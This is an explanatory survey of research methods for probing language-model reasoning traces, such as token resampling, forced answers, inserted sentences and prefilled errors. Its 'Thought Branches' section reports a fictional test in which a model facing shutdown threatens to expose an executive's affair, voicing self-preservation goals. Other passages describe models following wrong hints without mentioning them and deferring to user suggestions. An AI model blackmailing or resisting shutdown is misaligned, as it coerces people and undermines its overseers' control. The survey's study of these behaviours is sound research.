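*Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for the reverse, single tokens at which the success rate drops sharply, in several models including Qwen3. Incorrect traces contained more of these cliff tokens than correct ones in every model except Llama-3.2-1B. In just over half of that model's incorrect traces, the success rate was never high enough for a qualifying drop of at least 18 points. Incorrect traces would have more drops anyway, because their success rate has to end near zero. A more useful finding is that a trace can still reach the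 right answer after a cliff token. Qwen3-4B solved a problem from AIME 2025 after writing two of them.

When the experimenters cut incorrect traces just before a cliff token and resampled, the models recovered much more often than when the token stayed in place. This confirms the drop was real, though its size is probably exaggerated if the experimenters used the same samples to pick the token and to measure the drop.

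### Searching for single tokens at lower cost

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes pivotal token search, a method that avoids sampling at every position. It estimates the success rate before and after a segment of the response. If the two rates differ by less than a chosen threshold, the search discards the segment. Otherwise it splits the segment in two and repeats the test on each part until it reaches single tokens. In a response of 1,024 tokens with one pivotal token, this takes 12 estimates instead of 1,025.

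The search misses pivotal tokens whose effects cancel out. If the chance of success rises from 30% to 80% and falls back to 30% within one segment, the two ends match and the search stops. According to the Phi-4 report, the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the chance of success moves almost entirely in one direction.

In the paper's example, GPT-4o solved a maths problem with an initial success rate of 31%. The experimenters sampled 529 continuations from every token, which brings the standard error down to about 2 percentage points. The word "negative", with a probability of 0.31, made success likely, whereas greedy decoding would have written "product". A later token with a probability of only 0.12 lowered the chance of success again. Many other low-probability tokens hardly affected the result.

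Microsoft used the search to make training data, pairing a token that raised the success rate with one that lowered it at the same position. Pivotal tokens were often not mistakes, even when they made a wrong answer more likely. In one algebra problem, two ways of clearing the fractions were equally valid, but the model reached the correct answer more often with one of them.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Critical Tokens Matter* by studying incorrect solutions. They sampled 64 continuations after every token and defined the critical token as the first one after which none of the 64 was correct and the success rate stayed below 5% for the rest of the solution. In their main example, the critical token is "owed", and choosing "paid" instead would usually have led to the right answer.

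They found a critical token in all 100 solutions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K. These high counts are expected, because no continuation can succeed once a model has written a wrong final answer, so nearly every incorrect solution must pass such a point. Zero successes in 64 runs is also compatible with a true success rate of up to almost 5%.

The critical token differed from the token that people marked as the error in 65% of the GSM8K cases and 87% of the MATH cases. In MATH, it came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times. Continuations therefore often stopped reaching the right answer before the solution contained a visible mistake. When the critical token came after the error, some continuations that already contained the error had still reached the right answer, so the model had been able to recover.

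Lin and colleagues banned the critical token and made the model choose another in its place. About 30% of single continuations were then correct, and more than 90% of problems had at least one correct continuation out of 64. If the critical token is kept, both figures are zero by definition. Banning a token at a random earlier position would be a better baseline, because going back far enough gives the model another chance at the problem regardless of which token it replaces.

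Sampling 64 continuations per token took too much computation to build a training set, so they also developed a shortcut. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then looked for tokens to which the first copy assigned a low probability and the second a high one. On GSM8K this required as little as 0.002% of the computation that sampling did. The shortcut is only a proxy, because a token typical of wrong solutions isn't necessarily the one that made a particular solution fail.

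*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) still generates continuations, but only one per alternative, by greedy decoding. It starts from a correct solution and marks a token as critical if all reasonable alternatives lead to a wrong answer. Because one greedy continuation can't show how often an alternative succeeds, as resampling does, an alternative that succeeds 45% of the time can look as if it always fails. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) aims to use the model's internal representations to predict which candidates are better.

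### Resampling whole sentences

A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens has perhaps 150 sentences, and a sentence is more likely than a token to correspond to a step in the reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled 100 continuations from each sentence of 20 traces by a version of Qwen-14B fine-tuned on R1's output. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At that length, the procedure generates about 30 million tokens per trace, roughly a ninth of the estimate for resampling at every token.

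To measure what a sentence contributes, they compare the answers reached with the sentence in place and the answers reached when the model writes something else there. Often the model writes much the same sentence again, and then the comparison reveals little. Bogdan and colleagues therefore convert the sentences to numerical vectors that represent their meaning and keep only the continuations whose replacement is sufficiently different. The counterfactual importance of a sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two answer distributions:

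D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

Here P(a) is the share of samples that give answer a after a different sentence, and Q(a) is the share that give it after the original. The divergence is zero if the distributions match. It is infinite if an answer appears after a different sentence but never after the original, so small samples need smoothing.

In one example trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, where the model started to convert the number to decimal. The model calculated the decimal value, 419,430, and then the answer of 19 bits many sentences later.

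Sentences that set out a plan and sentences that express doubt or go back over earlier work, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", had higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. This is some evidence that backtracking sentences affect the answer, but the average for their category also includes plain expressions of confusion. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the word "wait", since replacing a sentence also removes whatever the model wrote after the word.

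The evidence is also narrow. The 20 traces came from 10 maths problems that the model solved between 25 and 75% of the time, the range where resampling can reveal the most. A sentence that mattered can have low measured importance if the model would have reached the same idea a little later by another route. Bogdan and colleagues mention this problem of overdetermined steps and note that they didn't formally examine error correction.

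### Cutting the trace and asking for the answer

The quickest method generates almost no text. The experimenter cuts the trace at some point, adds a cue that ends the reasoning, and reads the probabilities of the possible answers from the next-token distribution. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) did this at every tenth of the trace for three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. This takes eleven single-token queries per trace, including one with none of the trace.

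On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. To test whether the trace's content caused these gains, Ballon and colleagues replaced it with other text of the same length. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy across models and both benchmarks, in percentage points compared with no trace.

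| Text in place of the trace | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The original tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

The gains therefore come mostly from the trace's content about the specific question. Some of the benefit remains after shuffling, probably because the right answer's vocabulary is still there.

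The probabilities also depend on the cue and the formatting. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell between 90% and 100% of the way through the trace because 27% of its traces contained a formatting command for a boxed answer, which pushed the next token towards "A". Without the cuts at each tenth of the trace, this drop would have looked like a failure of reasoning.

Accuracy climbs gradually when averaged over many questions, but the change within a single trace can be much more abrupt. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured confidence in the answer after each sentence of 3,119 traces and found that the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This rise came after 13 to 23% of the tokens in Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The gradual average is compatible with these sudden jumps because averaging jumps at different places produces a smooth curve.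 Cutting a trace at every tenth of its length shows roughly where a jump happened, but not which sentence caused it.

A model can answer correctly at one cut and incorrectly at a later one. On GPQA Diamond, 7 to 11% of questions were answered correctly with no trace but incorrectly with the full trace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore records separately whether the model can give the correct answer at a cut and whether the answer stays correct at every later cut. It also excludes responses in which the model resumes its calculation after the cue, because those answers aren't immediate.

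Forcing an immediate answer can hide the most important step. In the problem about binary digits, Bogdan and colleagues found that this method completely misses sentence 13, where the model chose a better approach. The model hadn't carried out that approach yet, so it couldn't give the right answer. Across their 20 traces, forced answers ranked calculations as the most important sentences, while resampling gave more weight to plans and backtracking.

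Ballon and colleagues measured the same gap by giving a model's partial trace to a second, usually stronger model. They used cases where the first model's answer at that point was wrong. On GPQA Diamond, with the first 20% of the trace, the second model was right in 21 to 34% of cases if it had to answer immediately and in 43 to 68% if it could continue reasoning first. With 80% of the trace, the figures were 16 to 25% and 26 to 50%. The second model recovered less often when given more of the faulty trace, but at both lengths its immediate answers understated how often it could recover.

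## Forcing an alternative token or inserting a sentence

Resampling shows where in a trace the answers shift. To test whether a particular token or sentence causes the shift, an experimenter replaces it, leaves everything before it unchanged, and lets the model continue. The replacement can be a forced token from the model's top-k alternatives or injected text such as "Wait, I should check this".

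The result means little without controls. The most important control is to keep the original token and sample new continuations from it at the same temperature. Suppose a trace ended in a wrong answer, and 45% of continuations after a forced token are right. If 40% of new continuations after the original token are also right, the forced token made little difference and the original trace was an unlucky run.

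A second control is to force a different token that is about as improbable. Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 0.02, and forcing it raises the success rate from 10% to 40%. If forcing "Now", which also has a probability of 0.02, has the same effect, then almost any departure from the expected text would have helped, and the result is not evidence that "Wait" is special.

An experiment that injects a sentence needs a control that injects a neutral sentence of similar length and form. Any insertion adds tokens and interrupts the text, so only the difference between the two results reflects the injected sentence's meaning.

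### Why the probability of the forced token matters

Forcing a token that a model almost never writes reveals little about its normal behaviour. Suppose two tokens each raise the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with the other choices at a position, but one has a probability of 20% and the other 0.001%. In 100,000 ordinary runs that reach that position, the model writes the first token about 20,000 times and the second about once. The first therefore adds 10 points to the model's overall success rate at that position, and the second adds 0.0005. Forcing the first token shows what happens in a fifth of normal runs. Forcing the second is still useful for testing whether the model can recover from an error.

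This reasoning doesn't directly apply to whole sentences. A sentence of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a probability of 0.0006%, so nearly every specific sentence is improbable, including those the model writes itself. The relevant figure is how often, at that point, the model writes any sentence with the same meaning as the inserted one.

In a simpler test, *Cliff Tokens* deleted the first cliff token of each incorrect trace and resampled. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, 60% of continuations were right after the deletion and 23% with the token kept. These continuations were separate from the ones used to find the token, so selection didn't inflate the difference.

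Deleting a token is a weaker test than forcing another, because the model can write the same token again. If the token has probability p, and the success rate is a after it and b after the alternatives, then deleting it changes the success rate by

p·a + (1 − p)·b − a = (1 − p)(b − a)

When p = 0.99, the token can't lower the success rate by more than 1 percentage point. Cliff tokens require a measured drop of at least 18 points, yet *Cliff Tokens* classifies 48% of Qwen3-8B's cliff tokens as "deterministic", meaning the model gave them a probability above 99%. A real drop that large is impossible at these tokens, so these cases are probably sampling noise. With 64 continuations on each side and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone would produce a qualifying drop at about 3 in 1,000 positions, and a trace can have thousands of positions. To find out whether a near-certain token matters,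 an experimenter has to force a different token in its place.

### Chain-of-thought decoding

An early use of forced tokens was to find reasoning that greedy decoding missed. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave base models a question in the plain format "Q: … A:". They forced each of the ten most probable first tokens and decoded greedily from there.

In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and Kylar wants 16. Google's PaLM-2 Large answered "$60.00" with greedy decoding. When it started instead from the tenth-ranked first token, "We", it worked through the calculation and reached the right answer, $64. When asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, the model answered "odd" with greedy decoding, but in two of the alternative paths it first gave the year, 1964, and then correctly answered "even".

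To choose among the ten paths without knowing the right answer, Wang and Zhou measured the gap between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the n tokens of the final answer:

Δ = (1/n) Σₜ [p(most probable token at t) − p(second most probable token at t)]

The greedy "$60.00" scored 0.029 and the reasoned "$64" scored 0.994. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Greedy | Majority of 10 sampled answers | Chain-of-thought decoding |
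|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 Large, GSM8K | 34.8 | 40.6 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 9.9 | 12.9 | 25.1 |
| PaLM-2 Large, even or odd birth year | 57.0 | not reported | 95.0 |

Much of the gain comes from the selection rule. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, accuracy was 44% with greedy decoding, 37% when picking the path with the highest total probability, and 72% when picking the path with the highest Δ. Wang and Zhou checked those questions by hand and found that 88% of the paths with the highest Δ contained reasoning. Δ may mainly detect that the model has worked something out before answering. A wrong step could also lead to a confident answer, as in the example of the British head of state.

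Ordinary sampling rarely found these paths because the models were much more likely to start with a direct answer. Branching later was often less useful. In a maths problem, a path that began with the wrong number "5" seldom reached the right answer, although branching mid-sentence could still work in the birth-year task. The gains also shrank as tasks needed more steps. When PaLM-2 Large had to track a coin through two possible flips, accuracy rose from 70% to 94%, but with four possible flips it rose only from 48% to 55%.

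The method is now mostly of historical interest, because later training makes models write out their reasoning by default. Even in 2024, it raised an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K by only 7 points, from 31.2% to 38.2%. Prompting PaLM-2 Large to reason gave 75.1% with a single path, more than forcing tokens achieved with ten paths.

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) revisited the method in *GCoT-Decoding* and found that the most probable first tokens often lead to near-identical wrong answers. They therefore spread the ten starting tokens over ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to 89. They also went back and branched again at the first dip in a path where the written token's probability was below 0.2. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, greedy decoding scored 17.9%, the 2024 method 36.3% and the new method 41.7%, but with Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B the new method scored 3 to 4 points lower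 than the 2024 method. A first token at rank 89 can help find an answer, but it is usually far too improbable to show what the model normally does.

### The first token of a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out their working by default, but the first token still affects how much they write. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied three small models fine-tuned on R1's traces. Most traces began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and those beginning with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer. The difference persisted when the experimenters forced each of the four tokens on every question, so it did not arise only because harder questions led to different openings.

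The first token might have this effect only because it leads to different early text. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced the first token but kept the next 199 unchanged, then sampled continuations. The table shows the mean number of remaining reasoning tokens on GSM8K, with accuracy in brackets. The controls are continuations of the unedited text.

| Model | Long opening kept | Replaced by "To" | Short opening kept | Replaced by "Okay" |
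|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 (88.6%) | 419 (86.3%) | 48 (74.1%) | 510 (75.4%) |
| Qwen-7B | 1,019 (94.8%) | 483 (93.7%) | 43 (82.8%) | 75 (83.0%) |
| Llama-8B | 1,348 (89.0%) | 683 (86.6%) | 47 (54.5%) | 235 (56.3%) |

One token therefore affected the trace's length even though the 199 tokens after it were identical. Accuracy changed by less than 3 points, which means many of the extra tokens had little effect on the answer.

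Liu and colleagues then compared the next-token distributions under "First" and "Okay" at every position of the same text. The 10% of positions with the largest differences accounted for 69 to 82% of the total difference. When they blocked the network from reading the first token at the most sensitive positions, the gap in length shrank by 51 to 96%. Blocking it at every third position had less effect, even though this covered more positions.

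However, the edited texts are unusual because the model would seldom write a trace that opens with "To" and continues as if it had opened with "Okay." The experiment shows that the network keeps using the first token, but the size of the effect may partly reflect this mismatch.

### Fork-Think and the choice of where to branch

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many complete traces and take the majority answer. Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026) try to save computation in *Fork-Think with Confidence* by having the traces share a beginning. Their method generates up to 2,048 tokens by greedy decoding, picks one position, samples 32 continuations from there and takes a majority vote. It doesn't force an alternative token, so a continuation can begin with the same token as the greedy path.

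Fork-Think chooses the position i with the lowest value of

cᵢ = (1/10) Σⱼ log pᵢⱼ

where the sum covers the ten most probable tokens. Al-Khalili and colleagues describe this as the position where the model is least confident, but the printed formula selects the opposite. If ten tokens have a probability of 0.1 each, the average is −2.30. If one has 0.991 and nine have 0.001, it is −6.22. The lowest average therefore belongs to a sharply peaked distribution.

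The tokens at the chosen forks fit this reading. The most frequent are variables, digits, and equals, plus and minus signs. Parts of formulas were among the tokens with the lowest entropy in the study at Alibaba and Tsinghua. Al-Khalili and colleagues argue that the forks are important because 83% of them on AIME 2024 come right after or in the middle of a key reasoning step, such as an equation. But equations fill much of a maths solution, so the 83% should be compared with the share for random positions.

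Fork-Think used 3 to 30% fewer tokens than generating 32 complete traces. Across three models and three benchmarks, its accuracy was higher in five of the nine cases, equal in one and lower in three, with an average gain of 0.4 points. The largest gain was from 62.6% to 66.6%, for Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus on AIME 2025. The largest loss was from 66.9% to 62.1%, for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond.

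The choice of fork probably contributes little to these results. With the DeepSeek model on AIME 2024, accuracy was 86.0% whether the method chose the fork by lowest average, highest average or highest entropy. The saving comes from sharing the text before the fork.

Al-Khalili and colleagues also report that accuracy was often lower when the fork fell in the first two fifths of the 2,048 tokens. One possible reason is that an early fork keeps less of the greedy text and leaves more tokens to random sampling, any of which could lead to a wrong answer. The evidence for this is weak because each question has only one fork, so early and late forks come from different questions, and harder questions may fork earlier. When they limited the greedy path to 512 tokens, which made every fork early, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only from 81.8% to 81.1%. Forking the same question at several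 positions would be a better test.

### Inserting one sentence into an agent's reasoning

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a single injected sentence. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had to move through a 9 × 9 grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model wrote a reasoning trace before each move, and the experimenters could force an immediate answer at any point in the trace and read the probabilities of the four possible moves.

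They selected 240 partial traces, with 40 in each of six bands according to how probable the model's eventual move already was. To each they added one of three sentences, giving 720 evaluations:

- A counter-evidence sentence began "Wait, I should double-check this" and went on to state that the second most probable move was correct.
- A neutral sentence had a similar form but named no move.
- A supportive sentence stated that the most probable move was correct.

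The neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. The supportive sentence raised the average probability of the preferred move from 0.757 to 0.989. For the counter-evidence sentence, the main analysis covers the 201 cases where the suggested move differed from the one the model eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Cases that switched to the suggested move |
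|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

These percentages and the group sizes imply about 179 switches in 201 cases, or 89%. Most of the effect therefore comes from what the sentence says, not from the interruption. This effect can't be attributed to the word "wait", because the sentence also names a move. Separating the effect of "wait" from that of the named move would require a sentence that names the same move without "wait".

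One likely reason the effect weakens later in the trace is that the model is usually more certain by then. Suppose the leading move has a probability of 0.60 and the runner-up 0.30. The difference between their logits is ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69. With probabilities of 0.97 and 0.02, the difference is 3.88. A sentence that raises the runner-up's logit by 3 relative to the leader's would put the runner-up ahead in the first case but not in the second.

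The correlations are consistent with this explanation but don't show that certainty is the main cause. Certainty rose with position in the trace (0.54), and the chance of switching fell with both position (−0.44) and certainty (−0.42). After controlling for position, the correlation between certainty and switching was only −0.18. Greater certainty still went with less switching among cuts at similar positions, but much of the relationship was shared with position. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace, after six switches on average.

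Okcu and colleagues also paired the prompt for one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning received an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that belonged to the prompt. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the answer in only 5.8% of cases.

In all these tests, the model had to answer right after the inserted text, so it could not recheck the grid and reject a false statement. The 89% figure is therefore the rate at which its immediate preference changed. It probably overstates how often the final move would have changed if the model had been able to continue reasoning.

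### The dispute over off-policy text

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that inserting handwritten text can give a misleading picture of what drives a model's decisions. In their main test, a fictional scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. The model sometimes threatens to expose him. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, and let the model continue.

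The inserted sentences were handwritten, taken from other models' traces, or taken from the same model's traces in other runs. Macar and colleagues class all of these as off-policy. For the on-policy version, they sampled many next sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

Off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little on average. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions, so it didn't depend on choosing the most influential ones.

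The immediate effects were less clear. Macar and colleagues classified whether the text just after the insertion ignored it, acknowledged it without changing course, or changed the plan. The table gives the first and last categories for the blackmail scenario and for maths problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
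| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often, but it changed its plan only slightly more often. In maths, it ignored handwritten sentences least. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on the context, so a handwritten sentence fits more easily. It is therefore too strong to claim that off-policy text has weak effects in general.

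Resampled sentences have more effect than handwritten ones because their wording is different. A handwritten sentence that matched a resampled one token for token would lead to exactly the same outcome distribution. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", referred to the plan the model had just described, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit almost anywhere. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, and these still had less effect than resampled ones. High probability was evidently not enough, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agent's sentences lacked a specific objection or some subtler fit with the text.

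The large effect of the handwritten sentence in the grid experiment may be compatible with the blackmail results. The grid sentence named a specific answer, and the model had to respond at once. In the blackmail scenario, the sentences expressed general doubts, and the model could keep reasoning and return to its plan.

Deleting a sentence has a related problem, because the same idea often comes back later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured each idea's resilience, the number of rounds of resampling it took before the idea stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds. The researchers then compared outcomes using only continuations in which the idea never returned. Removing self-preservation statements hardly affected the decision, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, while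 removing plans had a larger effect.

This method prevents a removed idea from reappearing and masking the effect of its removal, but it introduces a selection problem. A continuation that never mentions a plan to blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, regardless of why the plan is absent. The figure for self-preservation is more informative because it is low even though the same selection could easily have inflated it.

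### Keeping the response and changing the prompt

An experimenter can also keep the model's text fixed and change what came before it. Macar and colleagues did this with 40 multiple-choice questions and a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. For each question, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, added longer and longer parts of the trace, and sampled new continuations. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Across their full set of traces, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt included the hint, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to question its reasoning.

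*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) applies the idea to every token. The researchers asked two open models whether the writer of a post about a personal conflict was in the wrong. One version of the prompt added that the user thought so. They then ran the same fixed response through the model after each prompt and compared the next-token distributions at every position. Since the response is identical, any difference comes from the user's suggestion.

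The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A search found that 4 of 500 Gemma responses mentioned the suggestion, compared with 113 of 500 for DeepSeek.

To find where the suggestion took effect, Im and colleagues trained a small additional network to edit the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token, so that the model's output matched what it would have produced under the other prompt. They then estimated how much each edit contributed. In Gemma, 29.5% of indentation tokens were among the top 5% of contributors, about six times the share expected by chance. Line breaks, punctuation, and words from the question such as "wrong" and "author" also ranked high. Words that seem central to the reasoning, such as "analyze", were not among the most frequent top contributors.

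These scores describe the added network's edits, so the experimenters also tested the original models. They copied the activations at filler tokens and at the question from a run with one prompt into a run with the other. This recovered 16.2% of the shift in Gemma's distributions and 19.3% in DeepSeek's. It recovered roughly 2 to 8 times as much as copying activations at the same number of random positions, depending on the model and the group of tokens. These positions matter more than average, but more than 80% of the shift remains unexplained, and the study covers only one kind of question and one suggestion.

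Im and colleagues changed the activations at the filler tokens, not the tokens themselves, so their result doesn't mean that replacing an indent with another character would change the answer. It does make a neutral control harder to choose. A blank line or a row of dots means nothing to a reader, but the network can still use those positions to carry information from the prompt. Experimenters should therefore measure the effect of a supposedly neutral insertion rather than assume it is zero.

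## Testing whether a model corrects an error placed in its own text

After a wrong token, a model can build on the error, as when "The current year is 2021" leads it to name Queen Elizabeth, or correct it, as in the invented trace where "Wait" comes before a check of the date. To measure how often each happens, an experimenter prefills a response that contains a known error.

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a repair. Checking only the final answer gives credit to a model that reaches the right answer without mentioning the mistake. A stricter measure requires the model to name the error and reject it, and the same model can do well on the first measure but badly on this one.

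### Errors that snowball

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third asked whether a number is prime, a third whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and a third whether a list of flights connects two cities. Asked whether 9,677 is prime, which it is, GPT-4 said it was not and factored it as 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

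GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT's was 98% of the time. The questions take several steps to work out, so the models were answering before they could work through those steps. The explanation that followed supported the first token. GPT-4 was wrong on 83% of the questions and ChatGPT on 60%. When the models were asked separately about the false claims in their explanations, GPT-4 rejected 87% and ChatGPT 67%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because an early mistake leads to further mistakes that the model wouldn't otherwise make.

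The rejection rates may overstate how well the models could identify false factors. Every number in the prime test was prime, so every claimed factor was false, and a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well without checking the factors.

Prompting the models to think step by step lowered the error rate to 4% for GPT-4 and 9% for ChatGPT. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, 55 still contained a claim that the model rejected when asked about it separately. Raising the temperature to 0.9 hardly changed the results. Zhang and colleagues suggested fine-tuning models on examples that give a wrong solution, then a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect", then the right solution.

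### The same error in two places

Asking about one factor in a new session changes where the claim appears, but it also removes the rest of the conversation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025; extended in a 2026 revision) tests each error in two positions with the same wording. In the external condition, the error is in the user's message and the model replies to it. In the internal condition, the same text begins the model's own response and the model continues from there.

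In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong text is "The answer is 3." When the user wrote this text, the model replied that the answer is 2. When the same text was placed in the model's own output, the model ended its turn without correcting it.

The benchmark has three sets of errors. SCLI5 contains 286 trivial questions like this one. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 solutions to school maths problems, each with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted. PRM800K-SC contains 448 solutions to harder problems, with errors that language models made while trying to solve them.

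The self-correction blind spot is the share of a model's ability to correct an error that is lost when the error is in its own output:

blind spot = 1 − A(internal) / A(external)

Here A is the share of responses that reach the right final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model fine-tuned on R1's traces, scored 0.906 on SCLI5 with external errors and 0.462 with internal ones. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.462/0.906 = 0.49, meaning its accuracy was about half as high with internal errors. A value of 1 means the model never recovers from the error in its own output, and a negative value means it is more accurate with an error in its own output than with the user's error.

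Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%, but individual results varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B solved 65.2% of GSM8K-SC with external errors and only 1.9% with internal ones, a blind spot of 97%. Qwen2.5-7B's blind spot on SCLI5 was only 18%. Among closed models that still accepted prefilled responses, Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4%. Its largest gap was on the trivial questions, where it scored 99.7% with external errors and 42.7% with internal ones, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the failures.

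The two conditions differ both in who appears to have made the error and in where it falls in the conversation. When the error is in a user's message, the model starts a new turn to reply. In the internal condition, the text may already read as a finished answer, so the model is likely to end its turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the conversation.

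The formula also compares totals, not individual questions. If a model corrects some errors only in its own output and an equal number only in the user's message, the blind spot is zero, even though the model's behaviour clearly depends on where the error appears.

### Training data and reasoning models

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. Tsui's first piece of evidence is a count of markers such as "wait", "but", "however", "no" and "hmm" in eight fine-tuning datasets. In all five ordinary instruction datasets, the median example had no markers and the 95th percentile was 1. The median was 30 in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3, two large collections of reasoning traces.

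These counts don't adjust for length, and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers. The pattern also doesn't hold in s1K-1.1, a small dataset made for training reasoning models, where the median was zero.

Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two passes over 5,306 short traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, and the model's average blind spot fell by 76.0%. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy when the error was in its own text rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of checking rather than the maths it needed for the test.

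Part of the reduction in the blind spot comes from lower accuracy with external errors, which fell from 79.7% to 67.8% on SCLI5 and from 65.2% to 55.6% on GSM8K-SC. If that accuracy had stayed the same, the blind spots after training would have been 0.22 and 0.44 instead of 0.09 and 0.35, which would still have been a large improvement. The experiment shows that training on traces with corrections can greatly reduce the blind spot, but a lack of such traces may not be its only cause.

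Reasoning models have small blind spots, and some are negative, meaning the model does better when the error is in its own text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B solved 91.6% of GSM8K-SC with internal errors and 88.9% with external ones, a blind spot of −0.03. The Qwen3 models allow a closer comparison because the same weights can run with or without a reasoning trace. With internal errors, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% across the three datasets without reasoning and 89.4% with it. The model therefore had the ability to correct the errors even when it ran without reasoning.

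### Appending "Wait" to an error

Tsui then tested whether a single word could start a correction. The table gives the average accuracy of the non-reasoning models, in percent, with each word appended directly after the internal error. The last column shows the external condition for comparison.

| Dataset | Nothing appended | "However" | "But" | "Wait" | External error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
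| SCLI5 | 49.9 | 89.7 | 92.2 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0 | 43.8 | 43.0 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

Appending "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%, without training. It also brought several models close to their reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 56.7% with internal errors and 90.2% with "Wait", compared with 90.8% for R1.

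"Wait" has at least two effects here. It signals a second look, and it stops the model from ending its turn. "But" and "However" do both too, so comparing them with "Wait" can't separate the effects. A neutral word such as "So" would be a better control.

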